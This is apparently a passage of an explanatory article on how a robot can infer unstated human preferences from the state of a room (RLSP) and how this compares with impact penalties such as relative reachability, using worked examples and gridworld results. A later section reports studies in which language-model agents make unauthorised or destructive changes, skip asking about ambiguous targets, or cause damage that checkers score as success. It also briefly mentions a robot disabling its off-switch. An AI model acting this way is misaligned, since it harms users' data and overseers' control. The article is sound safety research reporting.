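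$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \left( f(s_t) + \mathbb{E}_{s'_{t+1}}\left[F_{t+1}(s'_{t+1})\right] - F_t(s_t) \right)$$

$F_t(s)$ is the feature total that the robot expects from step $t$ until it arrives, if Alice is in state $s$ and follows the current policy. Each term in brackets compares the total expected just after Alice's choice with the total expected just before it, so the term doesn't depend on which state her choice happened to lead to.

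Observed minus expected can give the wrong gradient when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Alice has only one way across the room, the uneven floor gives the vase a 1 in 10 chance of toppling on each crossing, and this time it topples and breaks. Observed minus expected is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, which raises the weight on broken vases, as though she had wanted the vase broken. The exact gradient instead compares the expected number of broken vases before and after she chooses an action. Because she has only one option, both are 0.1 and the term is correctly zero. When actions have certain outcomes, as in the main example, the exact gradient reduces to observed minus expected.

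Next the robot has to do without the recording. The gradient for a single state is an average of the gradients for the trajectories that end in it:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The weight $p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)$ is the probability of a possible past $\tau$, given the observed state and the current reward weights. The robot computes what it would have learned from a recording of each possible past, and counts the more probable ones more heavily. Lindner and Shah describe the resulting step as a move towards what the person must have done and away from what she would do if the current reward were correct.

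For the intact vase, the average covers only one past, in which Alice always goes around. That past contains no broken states, so the gradient is zero minus the expected number of broken states. At $w = 0$ with one pass, Alice breaks the vase half the time, and the gradient is −0.5. With two passes, there are four equally likely pasts. Alice breaks the vase on the first pass in two of them, which contain two broken states each. She breaks it on the second pass in one, which contains one broken state, and never breaks it in the other. The expected number is therefore 5/4, and the gradient is −1.25. Both gradients are negative, so the robot lowers $w$, and it lowers it more when the vase has survived two passes.

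If the robot had found the vase broken after two passes, it would have had three possible histories to weigh. At $w = 0$ they are equally likely and contain 5/3 broken states on average, so the gradient is $5/3 - 5/4$, or about +0.42, and $w$ goes up. At $w = -2$, the history in which Alice broke the vase on the last pass gets 79 per cent of the weight, because someone who minds breaking it would have been more careful on the first pass, when a breakage would have left the vase broken for longer. The robot's current guess about her preferences therefore affects how likely it thinks each history is, which in turn affects its next guess.

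That circularity has a cost. For demonstrations with a linear reward, Ziebart and colleagues could rely on convexity: there is one peak, and gradient steps lead to it. The sum over pasts removes this guarantee. In general, $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ may have several peaks, one for each sort of story that would explain the room, and the answer may depend on where the search began. (The intact vase has only one past and no such problem.)

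### Avoiding the list of pasts

The vase example has four pasts with two passes and 1,024 with ten. In a room where Alice has five actions at each step, twenty steps allow about 95 trillion action sequences. RLSP avoids listing them by using dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by storing and reusing the answers to shorter ones. This works because pasts that reach the same state at the same step can share the calculations for all later steps.

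First the robot solves the soft Bellman equations backwards from step 0 to get the policy. Another backward pass gives the expected feature totals, starting from $F_0(s) = f(s)$:

$$F_{t}(s) = f(s) + \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi_{t}(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{t+1}(s')$$

Then it works forwards from the starting state and keeps two quantities for every state. One is the probability $p_t(s)$ of being there at step $t$. The other, $G_t(s)$, is a running sum of the gradient contributions of all the pasts that reach $s$ at that step, each multiplied by its probability:

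$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s) \left( p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s) \right)$$

Here $g_t(s,a)$ is the bracketed term of the trajectory gradient, and $G_{-T}$ is zero everywhere because no actions have been taken yet. At the end, the gradient is $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$.

With two passes and $w = 0$, the backward pass gives 1.25 expected broken states from the start. After one pass around the vase the expectation is 0.5, and after one pass through it, 2. Going around on the first pass therefore contributes $0.5 - 1.25 = -0.75$. Alice does this half the time, so the intact state carries $G = -0.375$ and probability 0.5 into the second pass. Going around again contributes −0.5. The final sum for the intact state is

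$$G_0 = 0.5 \times (0.5 \times (-0.5) - 0.375) = -0.3125$$

Its probability is 0.25, and dividing gives −1.25, the same number as before.

A room with 25 squares and one vase has 50 states. With five possible actions at each of twenty steps, each forward pass handles 5,000 combinations of step, state and action, whereas a list of every possible history would need trillions of entries. Shah compares the algorithm to value iteration, the standard method for planning in small environments. The computation for both methods grows with the number of states, so both are practical only when there are few states.

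### Why RLSP needs a prior

In the vase example, following the gradient alone never settles on a finite $w$. The gradient is minus the expected number of broken states, and that number is above zero for every finite $w$. Lowering $w$ therefore always makes the intact vase slightly more probable, so the best value is minus infinity. The robot would conclude from a single pass that no task could justify risking the vase.

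Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on zero, which makes large weights improbable before the robot observes anything. They add the gradient of the prior's logarithm to the gradient above. For a standard normal prior this term is $-w$, so the search stops where $w$ equals minus the expected number of broken states, at about −0.40 for one pass and −0.73 for two. With two passes, a start at zero and a step size of 0.3, $w$ moves to −0.375, then to −0.56, and converges to −0.73.

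Ten passes bring the estimate to only about −1.16, despite a likelihood ratio of 860, because that ratio is evidence against indifference. Once $w$ is low enough to explain why the vase survived, the data barely distinguish between stronger and weaker dislikes, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

The size of the estimate therefore depends partly on the standard deviation chosen for the prior. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 moves the estimate after a single pass from −0.40 to −1.04, but doesn't change its sign. If the robot only had to satisfy Alice's inferred preferences in this one-feature room, the size wouldn't matter, because any negative weight would make it go around the vase. The size matters when the robot has to weigh protecting the vase against doing a task.

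### Sampling the whole range of answers

Gradient ascent returns one set of weights without measuring their uncertainty, so an estimate of −0.40 after one pass comes with no indication that the evidence is limited. Shah and colleagues also give a version of the algorithm that approximates the posterior distribution, meaning the probability of every possible set of weights given the observed state.

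The robot estimates the posterior over reward weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples by taking a random walk that spends more time where the probability is higher. The robot draws starting weights from the prior, solves the soft Bellman equations and calculates $p(s_0 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, the likelihood times the prior. It then proposes new weights a short random distance away and calculates the same product for them. If the new product is larger, the robot moves to the new weights. If it is smaller, the robot moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stays where it is. After each round, it adds its current weights to a list, which approximates the posterior after many rounds.

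In the two-pass example with a standard normal prior, moving from $w = 0$ to $w = -1$ raises the product by about half, so the robot accepts the proposal. Moving to $w = 1$, which would mean that Alice likes broken vases, cuts the product to 13 per cent of its former value, so the robot accepts that proposal about one time in eight.

After one pass, the exact posterior has a mean of about −0.41 and a standard deviation of about 0.91, only slightly narrower than the prior's 1. There is still nearly a one-in-three chance that Alice likes broken vases. After ten passes, the mean is about −1.4, the standard deviation is about 0.55, and the chance that she likes them broken is around 3 in 10,000. A robot with only the point estimates, −0.40 after one pass and −1.16 after ten, would miss most of this difference.

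Shah and colleagues suggest several uses for the extra information in the posterior. The robot could plan cautiously, find out which features it is unsure about, or ask Alice when a confident inference conflicts with her instructions. They pursued none of these. In early experiments they reduced each posterior to its mean, found the method slower and noisier than gradient ascent, and tested it no further. Each proposed reward requires solving the soft Bellman equations again, although starting from the previous solution helps. The most similar method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which samples rewards based on demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had shown it working only in relatively simple environments. Dropping the posterior seems a pity, because a single state often leaves a lot of doubt.

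### What the robot must already know

Every step of the calculation uses $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the model of the room that Shah and colleagues assume the robot has. If that model treated the vase as unbreakable, the gradient would be zero. The robot also needs $T$ and either the starting state or a probability for each possible starting state. The algorithm doesn't estimate these inputs, which enter the forward recursion at its first step.

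Somebody also has to write the features by hand, because one state is too little evidence for the robot to invent its own. Lindner and Shah point out that a reward function free to take any form could give a point to the observed state and nothing to any other. This would explain the room perfectly but reveal nothing about what Alice wants. A short list of features rules it out, because a weight on broken vases has to apply in every state with a broken vase. The choice of features therefore partly determines what RLSP infers. If nobody lists scratches on the floor, RLSP can't conclude that Alice minds them.

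Finally, the room must have few enough states for the robot to store numbers for each one. In a room with 25 squares, adding one vase that can be intact or broken doubles the number of states from 25 to 50. Twenty breakable objects raise it to about 26 million, and forty, which is fewer objects than most kitchens contain, raise it to more than 27 trillion.

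## Leaving things alone by inferring preferences or by penalising change

A robot can also protect Alice's vase without inferring anything about Alice. Its designer can charge it for changing the room, whether or not anyone would mind. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that the robot does not need to cause in order to achieve its objective. An impact penalty builds this into the reward:

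$$r_{\text{total}}(s_t) = r_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here $s'_t$ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares the room with at step $t$. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use an omelette to explain why they prefer penalising irreversible changes to banning them. A ban would save the vase, but the robot could never break an egg. With a well-chosen penalty, the robot would not break a vase to shorten its path slightly, but it would break eggs to make an omelette. The penalty treats eggs and vases alike, so the robot can distinguish them only by how much task reward it gains from breaking them.

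### Three measures of change

The simplest measure of change is the distance between the present features and the observed ones, $\|f(s) - f(s_0)\|$, which Shah and colleagues compare with RLSP. Breaking a vase increases this distance, so penalising it encourages the robot to walk around the vase. But the penalty counts every listed feature, including those that change by themselves. Being at the purple door is a feature of Alice's room, so the robot is penalised even for going there when she asks it to.

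Krakovna and colleagues instead measure what the robot can no longer bring about. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the probability that the robot can get there at all. With a smaller $\gamma$, states that take longer to reach count for less. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states, compared with the baseline:

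$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\left(0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\right)$$

The sum runs over all $n$ states. In the room with 25 squares and one vase, breaking the vase makes about half of the 50 states permanently unreachable. With $\gamma = 1$ the penalty is therefore about $0.5\lambda$, while walking around incurs no penalty because the robot can walk back. In the earlier example, the short path scored 6 over ten moments and the detour scored 4. If the penalty applies at each of the eight moments when the vase is broken, any $\lambda$ above 0.5 makes the detour better. If it applies only once, when the vase breaks, $\lambda$ must exceed 4.

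The average over states corrects a fault in simpler penalties, which depend only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline. Once one vase is broken the robot can't return, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that a robot had to push out of its way. Under the simpler penalty, the robot pushed the box into a corner from which the box could never be recovered, because pushing it in any direction already incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability prevented this, but it only partly solves the problem of the hundred vases. With $\gamma = 1$, each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so $d_{RR}$ is about 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, which leaves almost no added penalty for breaking the other ninety.

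Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend the idea from states to goals. In *attainable utility preservation*, the robot has a set of auxiliary reward functions and pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$r_{AUP}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the robot could expect under auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, with later rewards discounted. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose the auxiliary goals are keeping the vase whole and standing at the window, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing now. Stepping on the vase cuts the vase goal's value to 0 and leaves the window goal's at 10, so the fraction is 10/20. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in their experiments, the penalty for that step is about a third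 of a point.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in small gridworlds and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to overlap between goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and the correct but unknown goal may well be one of them. However, too large a penalty makes the robot useless. With $\lambda$ above 1, it never reached its destination, because arriving ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable.

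Their formula also penalises gains in ability. If someone is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch increases what the robot can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the robot may also hold back from changes people would welcome.

### Choosing the baseline

The observed state is the obvious baseline, but using it can penalise the robot for changes that would happen without it. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with this baseline both relative reachability and attainable utility led the robot to take the dish off the belt.

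A designer can avoid this by comparing the room with what it would have become if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase before it falls off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so keeping it intact counts as a change. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt.

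The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the robot is penalised for each change only once. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase being destroyed some time after the robot puts it on a belt, the robot also has to predict what would follow if it did nothing from then on. As Flo notes in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, this baseline also removes the robot's incentive to stop an unwanted delayed effect it has already set in motion. People sometimes want the robot to undo its own effects.

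| Baseline | What must already suit people, according to Turner and colleagues | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state | The room as the robot found it | Taking the customer's sushi away |
| Inaction from the beginning | What would happen without the robot | Rescuing a vase, then letting it break |
| Inaction at each step | How people and processes respond to each action | Spilling coffee in a car at no cost, because the car would crash if the robot did nothing |

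Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilt coffee makes no difference compared with that baseline. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but admit that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five gridworlds. A planner with a perfect model of the world passed all five tests when it used the stepwise baseline and was penalised for gains as well as losses. Relative reachability, which used its original baseline and penalised only losses, failed two. The researchers expect it would pass with the planner's settings, so the choice of baseline and of which changes to penalise may matter more than whether the penalty counts states or goals.

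### Why doing nothing is usually a good default

Shah and colleagues argue that inaction is appealing only because people have already improved the state. In an invented example, a room has ten objects and ten places, and Alice wants each object in one particular place. She has put nine of them where she wants them. If the robot moves a random object to a random new place, it makes things worse 90 per cent of the time and better about 1 per cent of the time. If the objects lie at random instead, such a move makes things worse about 10 per cent of the time and better about 10 per cent of the time. The robot knows equally little about Alice's preferences in both cases, so leaving things alone is wise in the first case only because she has arranged the room.

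On this view, a penalty relies on the same human effort as RLSP but ignores the details. The second column of the table supports it, because Turner and colleagues describe each baseline as an assumption about how the environment came to suit the correct reward.

The argument works well against penalties on distance from the observed state, but less well against penalties on lost options. Even in the random room, the robot has a reason not to smash a vase, since Alice may turn out to want it and nobody can repair it. Relative reachability with $\gamma = 1$ does not penalise moving objects that the robot can return, so it doesn't depend on their current positions being good. It does assume that doing nothing is harmless, as the winding road shows.

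### What each approach can protect

Inferring preferences has an advantage over penalising change when people want something irreversible. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, a toy train needs fresh batteries to keep running, and the supply can't be replenished. The robot finds the train running and one of the two batteries gone. Alice, the human in the gridworld, evidently thought the train was worth a battery, so the robot has reason to use the other one. Under a penalty on change, using it would count as damage. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a penalised robot that buys coffee instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine.

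Penalties do better when Alice's behaviour reveals little about her preferences. If a vase stands far from any route she would take, it would have survived even if she didn't care about it, so RLSP learns almost nothing about whether she does and may send the robot straight through it. A penalty would still protect the vase, as well as things that people benefit from without maintaining them, such as breathable air. It also needs no model of how Alice makes choices. Turner and colleagues add that, unlike Shah and colleagues, they do not assume that the correct reward is linear in features.

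*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* argues for penalties because it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, but more feasible to preserve its ability to pursue that goal. This modest aim seems right when the robot has little evidence of what people want. But Alice's room contains a good deal of that evidence, and a penalty doesn't use it.

In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues object that Shah and colleagues' method, RLSP, uses the observed state as its baseline and so would be expected to interfere with things that change by themselves. This objection applies better to the feature-distance penalty than to RLSP, which has a model of how the room changes. RLSP can therefore explain a moving train's position without supposing that Alice wanted the train there, and it did so in Shah and colleagues' gridworld.

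*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal (2026)* raises the separate problem that relative measures of this kind protect the agent's own options. Suppose the robot moves Alice's glasses to a shelf that only the robot can reach. Relative reachability with $\gamma = 1$ gives no penalty, because the robot can always fetch them, even though Alice can't read without them.

The two approaches could also work together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people particularly want to keep within reach, and learning those weights from feedback. An inferred reward could also supply the weights. The robot would then be most careful with things Alice has visibly looked after, but would still have some reason to avoid breaking the vase she never walks past.

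### Impact penalties since 2019

Krakovna later moved from reachability to the ability to carry out future tasks, which she discussed in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner placed attainable utility preservation within the wider problem of stopping AI systems from seeking power. The older designs are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, adopts the stepwise baseline for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before acting.

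Scale has been the main obstacle to using impact measures. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated (2025)* still describes impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments, partly because they require an agent to observe the whole state.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids some of these problems by keeping the form of Turner's penalty but replacing its auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller language models. The penalty on an action increases as its scores move further from those of a cautious default. The system raises $\lambda$ after harmful outcomes and lowers it after harmless ones, to keep the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. The paper reports that realised rates closely matched the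 targets in a coding test and in text-based games. Because the evaluators are meant to flag objectionable actions, the method no longer penalises change as such.

### Do current agents leave other things alone?

The question has become practical because language-model agents now edit files, databases and calendars. Instructions to these agents usually leave out as much as Alice's request did. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a tendency to assume that actions are allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited them. That is close to giving zero weight to everything unmentioned. Vaughan gives the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulations as 0.019 per cent, up from 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5. The rate is low, but an agent may act very many times.

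Researchers find much higher rates of unauthorised changes when they design tasks to tempt an agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough (2026)* presents SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. A program checks the agent's actions against each task's list of permitted changes. In one task, the agent has to reply to a customer, and commenting on the linked internal ticket counts as a violation. Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change, ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

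Ambiguous requests account for much of this. When two emails fitted the description, for example, the agent was supposed to ask before acting, and in 38.8 per cent of runs on such tasks it did not. Violations averaged 8.4 per cent on the other tasks, and 4.1 per cent among runs that also achieved the goal. Violations were also more common where the target belonged to a larger structure, such as a recurring meeting (22.1 per cent of runs), than where it stood alone (9.4 per cent), although the tasks also differed in other ways. A policy of asking for confirmation cut violations by 52 to 71 per cent for three models but, as with a high $\lambda$, the added caution reduced goal completion, in this case by 13 to 17 percentage points.

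*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation (2026)* reports a more reassuring result from an audit of about 5,800 agent runs on business software, in which unrequested changes were rare. In the clearest exception, three of four models tried to replace an access token that the task only asked them to read. The audit covered the requests that agents sent, but did not compare the systems before and after. That comparison can matter, as one task in *No Task Fails Every Time (2026)* shows. Agents caused damage 58 times in that task. In 21 of those cases they left the field named in the goal untouched, and the standard checker scored all 21 as successes.

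Databases offer a test closer to Alice's room. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran 9,468 trials in which six small open models had access to a simulated shop's data on nine database systems. They marked one row in fifty as under legal hold and counted a loss only if the database's own recovery tools could not undo it. With default permissions, the loss rate ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent depending on the model. In 215 of the 392 trials with losses, only a backup copy of the orders table was lost. The copy is evidence that somebody wanted a backup. But one task told the agent to remove everything not on a list that omitted the copy, so deleting it may show obedience as much as a failure to notice that somebody wanted it.

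*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closest to testing the inference itself. Its 205 scenarios combine a simple request with unstated constraints that an agent can discover by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 per cent. However, the constraints also cover privacy, accessibility and catastrophic risks, and an agent can recognise many of those from general knowledge. An agent may also fail because it never explored the environment. *ClawsBench* (2026) includes a case that more directly involves an existing arrangement. When asked to lock down sensitive files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also withdrew public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose.

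None of these tests isolates inference from the existing state. An agent could pass SABench by following the permitted scope literally, without inferring anything from how people had arranged their calendars. A cleaner experiment would keep the instruction and the files the same and vary only the signs of effort, with the files sorted by hand in one version and scattered by a program in the other. If the agent were equally willing to rearrange both, it would not be using the evidence that RLSP uses.

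Developers can also train agents directly to respect people's work. OpenAI observed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna had asked whether measuring side effects was useful, or whether agents could learn to avoid them with human involvement. OpenAI's training is an attempt at the second option for one kind of side effect. But its simulated user makes the edits while the model is working, whereas Alice arranged her room before the robot arrived.

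## What the tests in small simulated worlds found

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, small simulated places divided into squares, where Alice has been at work before the robot arrives. They designed each world to isolate one property of the method, including one they knew was a weakness.

### Why the robot needs an errand

A robot that maximises the reward RLSP infers from a room can leave the vase intact by standing still, so the vase's survival doesn't show whether RLSP inferred Alice's preferences correctly. RLSP looks for a reward that explains why Alice left the room as she did, so the observed state is very likely to get the highest score available. The robot starts in that state and will usually stay there if it can. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his dissertation.

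The robot therefore gets a specified reward, usually for reaching a door, that leaves out part of the true reward. Each world also fixes Alice's starting state and the observed state. RLSP infers a reward from the observed state, and the robot plans with a weighted sum of the inferred and specified rewards. Shah and colleagues then calculate the plan's expected true reward as a fraction of what the best possible plan would earn. They also inspect the inferred weights, because a robot can behave well with odd weights.

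The tests compare RLSP with three simpler methods. The first follows the specified reward alone. The second adds a penalty for any difference between the features of the current state and those of the state the robot first observed. The third instead adds a relative reachability penalty, with $\gamma = 1$ and a baseline in which the robot never acts.

The feature penalty needs a list of features, relative reachability needs a model of how the world works, and RLSP needs both, plus the horizon and, in the main comparison, Alice's exact starting state. Some of RLSP's advantage must come from this extra information. But Shah and colleagues tuned the balance between the specified reward and the added term for every method, so a badly chosen setting does not explain why the penalties did worse.

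| World | What the specified reward omits | Specified reward alone | Feature-change penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Broken vases | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Broken vases and trains | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Everything | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds only with a small penalty | Succeeds only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
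| Batteries, hard | The running train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Broken vases | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

### The vase and the train

The first world is the room in which Alice asks for the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot sees that the vase is intact and knows where Alice started. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walks around the vase to the door. It also avoids the vase under either penalty. The test shows that RLSP works in the simplest case, but gives no reason to prefer it to a penalty.

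RLSP also mistakenly infers a small positive weight on carpets, which the 2019 paper uses as its opening example of something the finished room gives no evidence about. Because the starting state is known, few histories fit the observed state, and in this room most of those histories cross a carpet. RLSP treats the crossings as evidence that Alice likes carpets, although she crossed them only because they were on her way. The weight was too small to make the robot take a bad route.

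The second world adds a toy train that runs along a fixed track and breaks if anyone steps on it. This world tests whether a method can distinguish changes the robot causes from changes that happen anyway, following a suggestion by Krakovna and colleagues. One feature indicates whether the train is broken, and each position the train can occupy has its own feature.

The feature penalty does badly here. The robot goes straight to the train and breaks it, because a broken train stays put. The penalty applies to every departure from the observed features. A train that has moved along the track differs from the observed state in two features, its old position and its new one, whereas a train broken in its original position differs in only one. Breaking the train therefore incurs a smaller penalty than letting it move.

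Relative reachability avoids this because its baseline includes the train's movement but not the breakage. RLSP produces the same behaviour by inferring negative weights on broken vases and broken trains, for the same reason as in the first room. It infers no weight on any particular train position because its model already accounts for the movement. The robot crosses a carpet on its way to the door and leaves the vase and the train alone.

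### Apples and batteries

The third world has three apple trees and a basket that was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero in every state, so the robot has no instructions and has to infer from the basket that there is a job to do.

RLSP infers that apples in the basket are good, that apples on trees are bad and that carrying an apple is slightly good. With these weights the robot harvests apples, as Alice wants. A robot with only the specified reward may do anything, since every plan scores zero. Neither penalty leads to a harvest, because a penalty can only subtract from the reward and so gives the robot no reason to pick fruit. The comparison shows that RLSP can do something the penalties were never meant to do, not that they were badly designed.

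Shah and colleagues call the weights on carrying apples and on apples in trees spurious. They probably arise because in each delivery an apple leaves a tree, Alice carries it, and it ends up in the basket. A single observed state gives little basis for deciding which of these she wanted. The distinction makes no difference in this orchard, but in one without a basket, the same weights would still reward a robot for stripping the trees.

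In the fourth world, Alice has used one of two irreplaceable batteries to keep a toy train running. This world has no vase or carpets, and the train cannot break, but it stops after ten steps without a new battery. The true reward is for being at the purple door and for keeping the train running. The specified reward includes both in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

A robot that follows only the specified reward does well in the easy version, where the reward leaves nothing out, but lets the train stop in the hard version. Both penalties count using the last battery as damage. In the easy version, the reward for keeping the train running outweighs a small enough penalty, so the table gives both penalties a qualified success. In the hard version, the specified reward doesn't cover the train, so the train stops. RLSP succeeds in both versions. The robot picks up the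 battery, goes to the purple door and leaves the door only to supply the train.

The reward weights behind this success are ambiguous. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run and also that she doesn't want batteries. Shah and colleagues explain that these two preferences are nearly indistinguishable in this world. Suppose the only thing anyone can do with a battery is put it in the train. An Alice who loves the train and an Alice who can't stand having batteries lying around will both put one in, leaving a running train and one battery fewer. A recording of their actions might distinguish them, since the first has a reason to wait until the train needs power and the second has a reason to get rid of both batteries at once. The robot sees only the result, so it gives some weight to each explanation.

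In this world, the robot should use the second battery under either preference. But if someone moved it to a house with a drawer full of spare batteries and a rubbish bin, it would act very differently depending on which preference it had inferred. Larian and colleagues found this problem with feedback from a single environment, where weights that work in one layout can fail in another. Testing the robot only in the world where it learned will not reveal the problem.

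### A vase that Alice had no reason to pass

In the last world, the vase is well away from the shortest route between Alice's corner of the room and the door she was heading for, but it is on the robot's route to the purple door. RLSP infers a weight close to zero on broken vases, and the robot walks through the vase. Both penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on where Alice went.

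Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken this vase only by taking a very long detour, and that such histories contribute little to the likelihood. As an invented example, suppose that Alice gets one point for each moment at her door and that going past the vase would leave her six fewer moments there. If these are her only two routes, an Alice who doesn't care about the vase takes the long one about once in 400 times, so finding the vase intact is almost no evidence that she cares about it.

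A weight near zero is a fair summary of that evidence. The mistake comes at the next step, when the robot plans as though "no evidence that Alice minds" meant "Alice doesn't mind". The full posterior would show that the robot was nearly as uncertain about this vase as before it looked, but a single estimate of zero is the same whether the robot knows that Alice is indifferent or has no information about her preference.

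### When the robot does not know where Alice started

A real robot would rarely know what a room looked like before people began to use it. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely. The calculation then excludes starting states that could not have led to the observed one. For example, if the basket now holds two apples, Alice cannot have started with three in it.

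The additional starting states mainly weaken the evidence about Alice's preferences. In many of them, she has no occasion to break the vase, so the robot can infer less from its survival, and the negative weight on broken vases shrinks in both the first room and the train world. In the orchard, the basket may already have held one or two apples, in which case Alice picked fewer than the robot would otherwise assume and was presumably less interested in them. The weight on apples in the basket falls, but the robot still harvests well.

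The spurious positive weight on carpets also disappears. With a uniform prior, RLSP takes into account many more histories, a good number of which avoid the carpets, and the weight becomes very slightly negative. Shah and colleagues describe the earlier result as overfitting, meaning that RLSP had inferred a preference from accidental details of a few routes.

More surprisingly, the robot now protects the far-away vase, so it behaves better with less information about the past. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to her own door would have gone through the vase, so the vase's survival is again evidence of her preferences.

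In the example of a single pass, an intact vase favoured an Alice who minds breakages by about 1.8 to one. That ratio changes if the robot considers many possible starting places instead of one known start. Suppose that only a fifth of them would have taken Alice past the vase. An indifferent Alice then leaves it whole 90 per cent of the time and an Alice who minds does so nearly 98 per cent of the time, so the ratio is about 1.08 to one. This is weaker evidence than a robot would have if it knew she had passed the vase, but stronger than if it knew she had started in the far corner, where the ratio was practically one to one. Even weak evidence can be enough for the robot to go around the vase when the detour is short and nothing suggests that Alice wants the vase broken.

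Robots should still use what they know. If Alice really did start in the far corner, the intact vase is no more informative than it was before. The uniform prior helps because it makes the robot consider that people might have come from anywhere, which is usually true of a room in daily use. The fixed starting state was misleading because it accounted for only one short walk out of all the time Alice had spent in the room.

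Two weights move in other directions. One is the negative weight on broken trains in the train world, which grows slightly. Shah and colleagues suggest that Alice may start closer to the train under the uniform prior and so have more opportunities to break it.

The change in the battery world is more troubling. In this setup, Alice must have put the battery into the train two steps before the robot arrived. If the train started with very little charge, she must have let it stop even though a battery was available. Because RLSP includes such histories in its calculation, it gives a stopped train a weight close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive. It still infers a dislike of batteries, though a slightly weaker one.

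The robot still delivers the battery in both versions of the task. In the hard version, its instructions don't mention the train and the inferred reward hardly favours keeping it running, so the robot presumably delivers the battery because the inferred reward penalises batteries. This counts as a success in the test, even though the robot doesn't seem to be acting to keep the train running.

Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP is quite robust to a uniform prior and that designers need not choose this prior with particular care. This fits the robot's behaviour, which was at least as good with the uniform prior in every world, but the inferred weights were less stable.

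### When the robot has the wrong horizon

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP wrong values of the horizon $T$ but did not change the number of steps the robot acts for. They used the uniform prior throughout. With a known starting state, a wrong horizon often leads to a contradiction, because no history of that length connects the starting state to the observed one.
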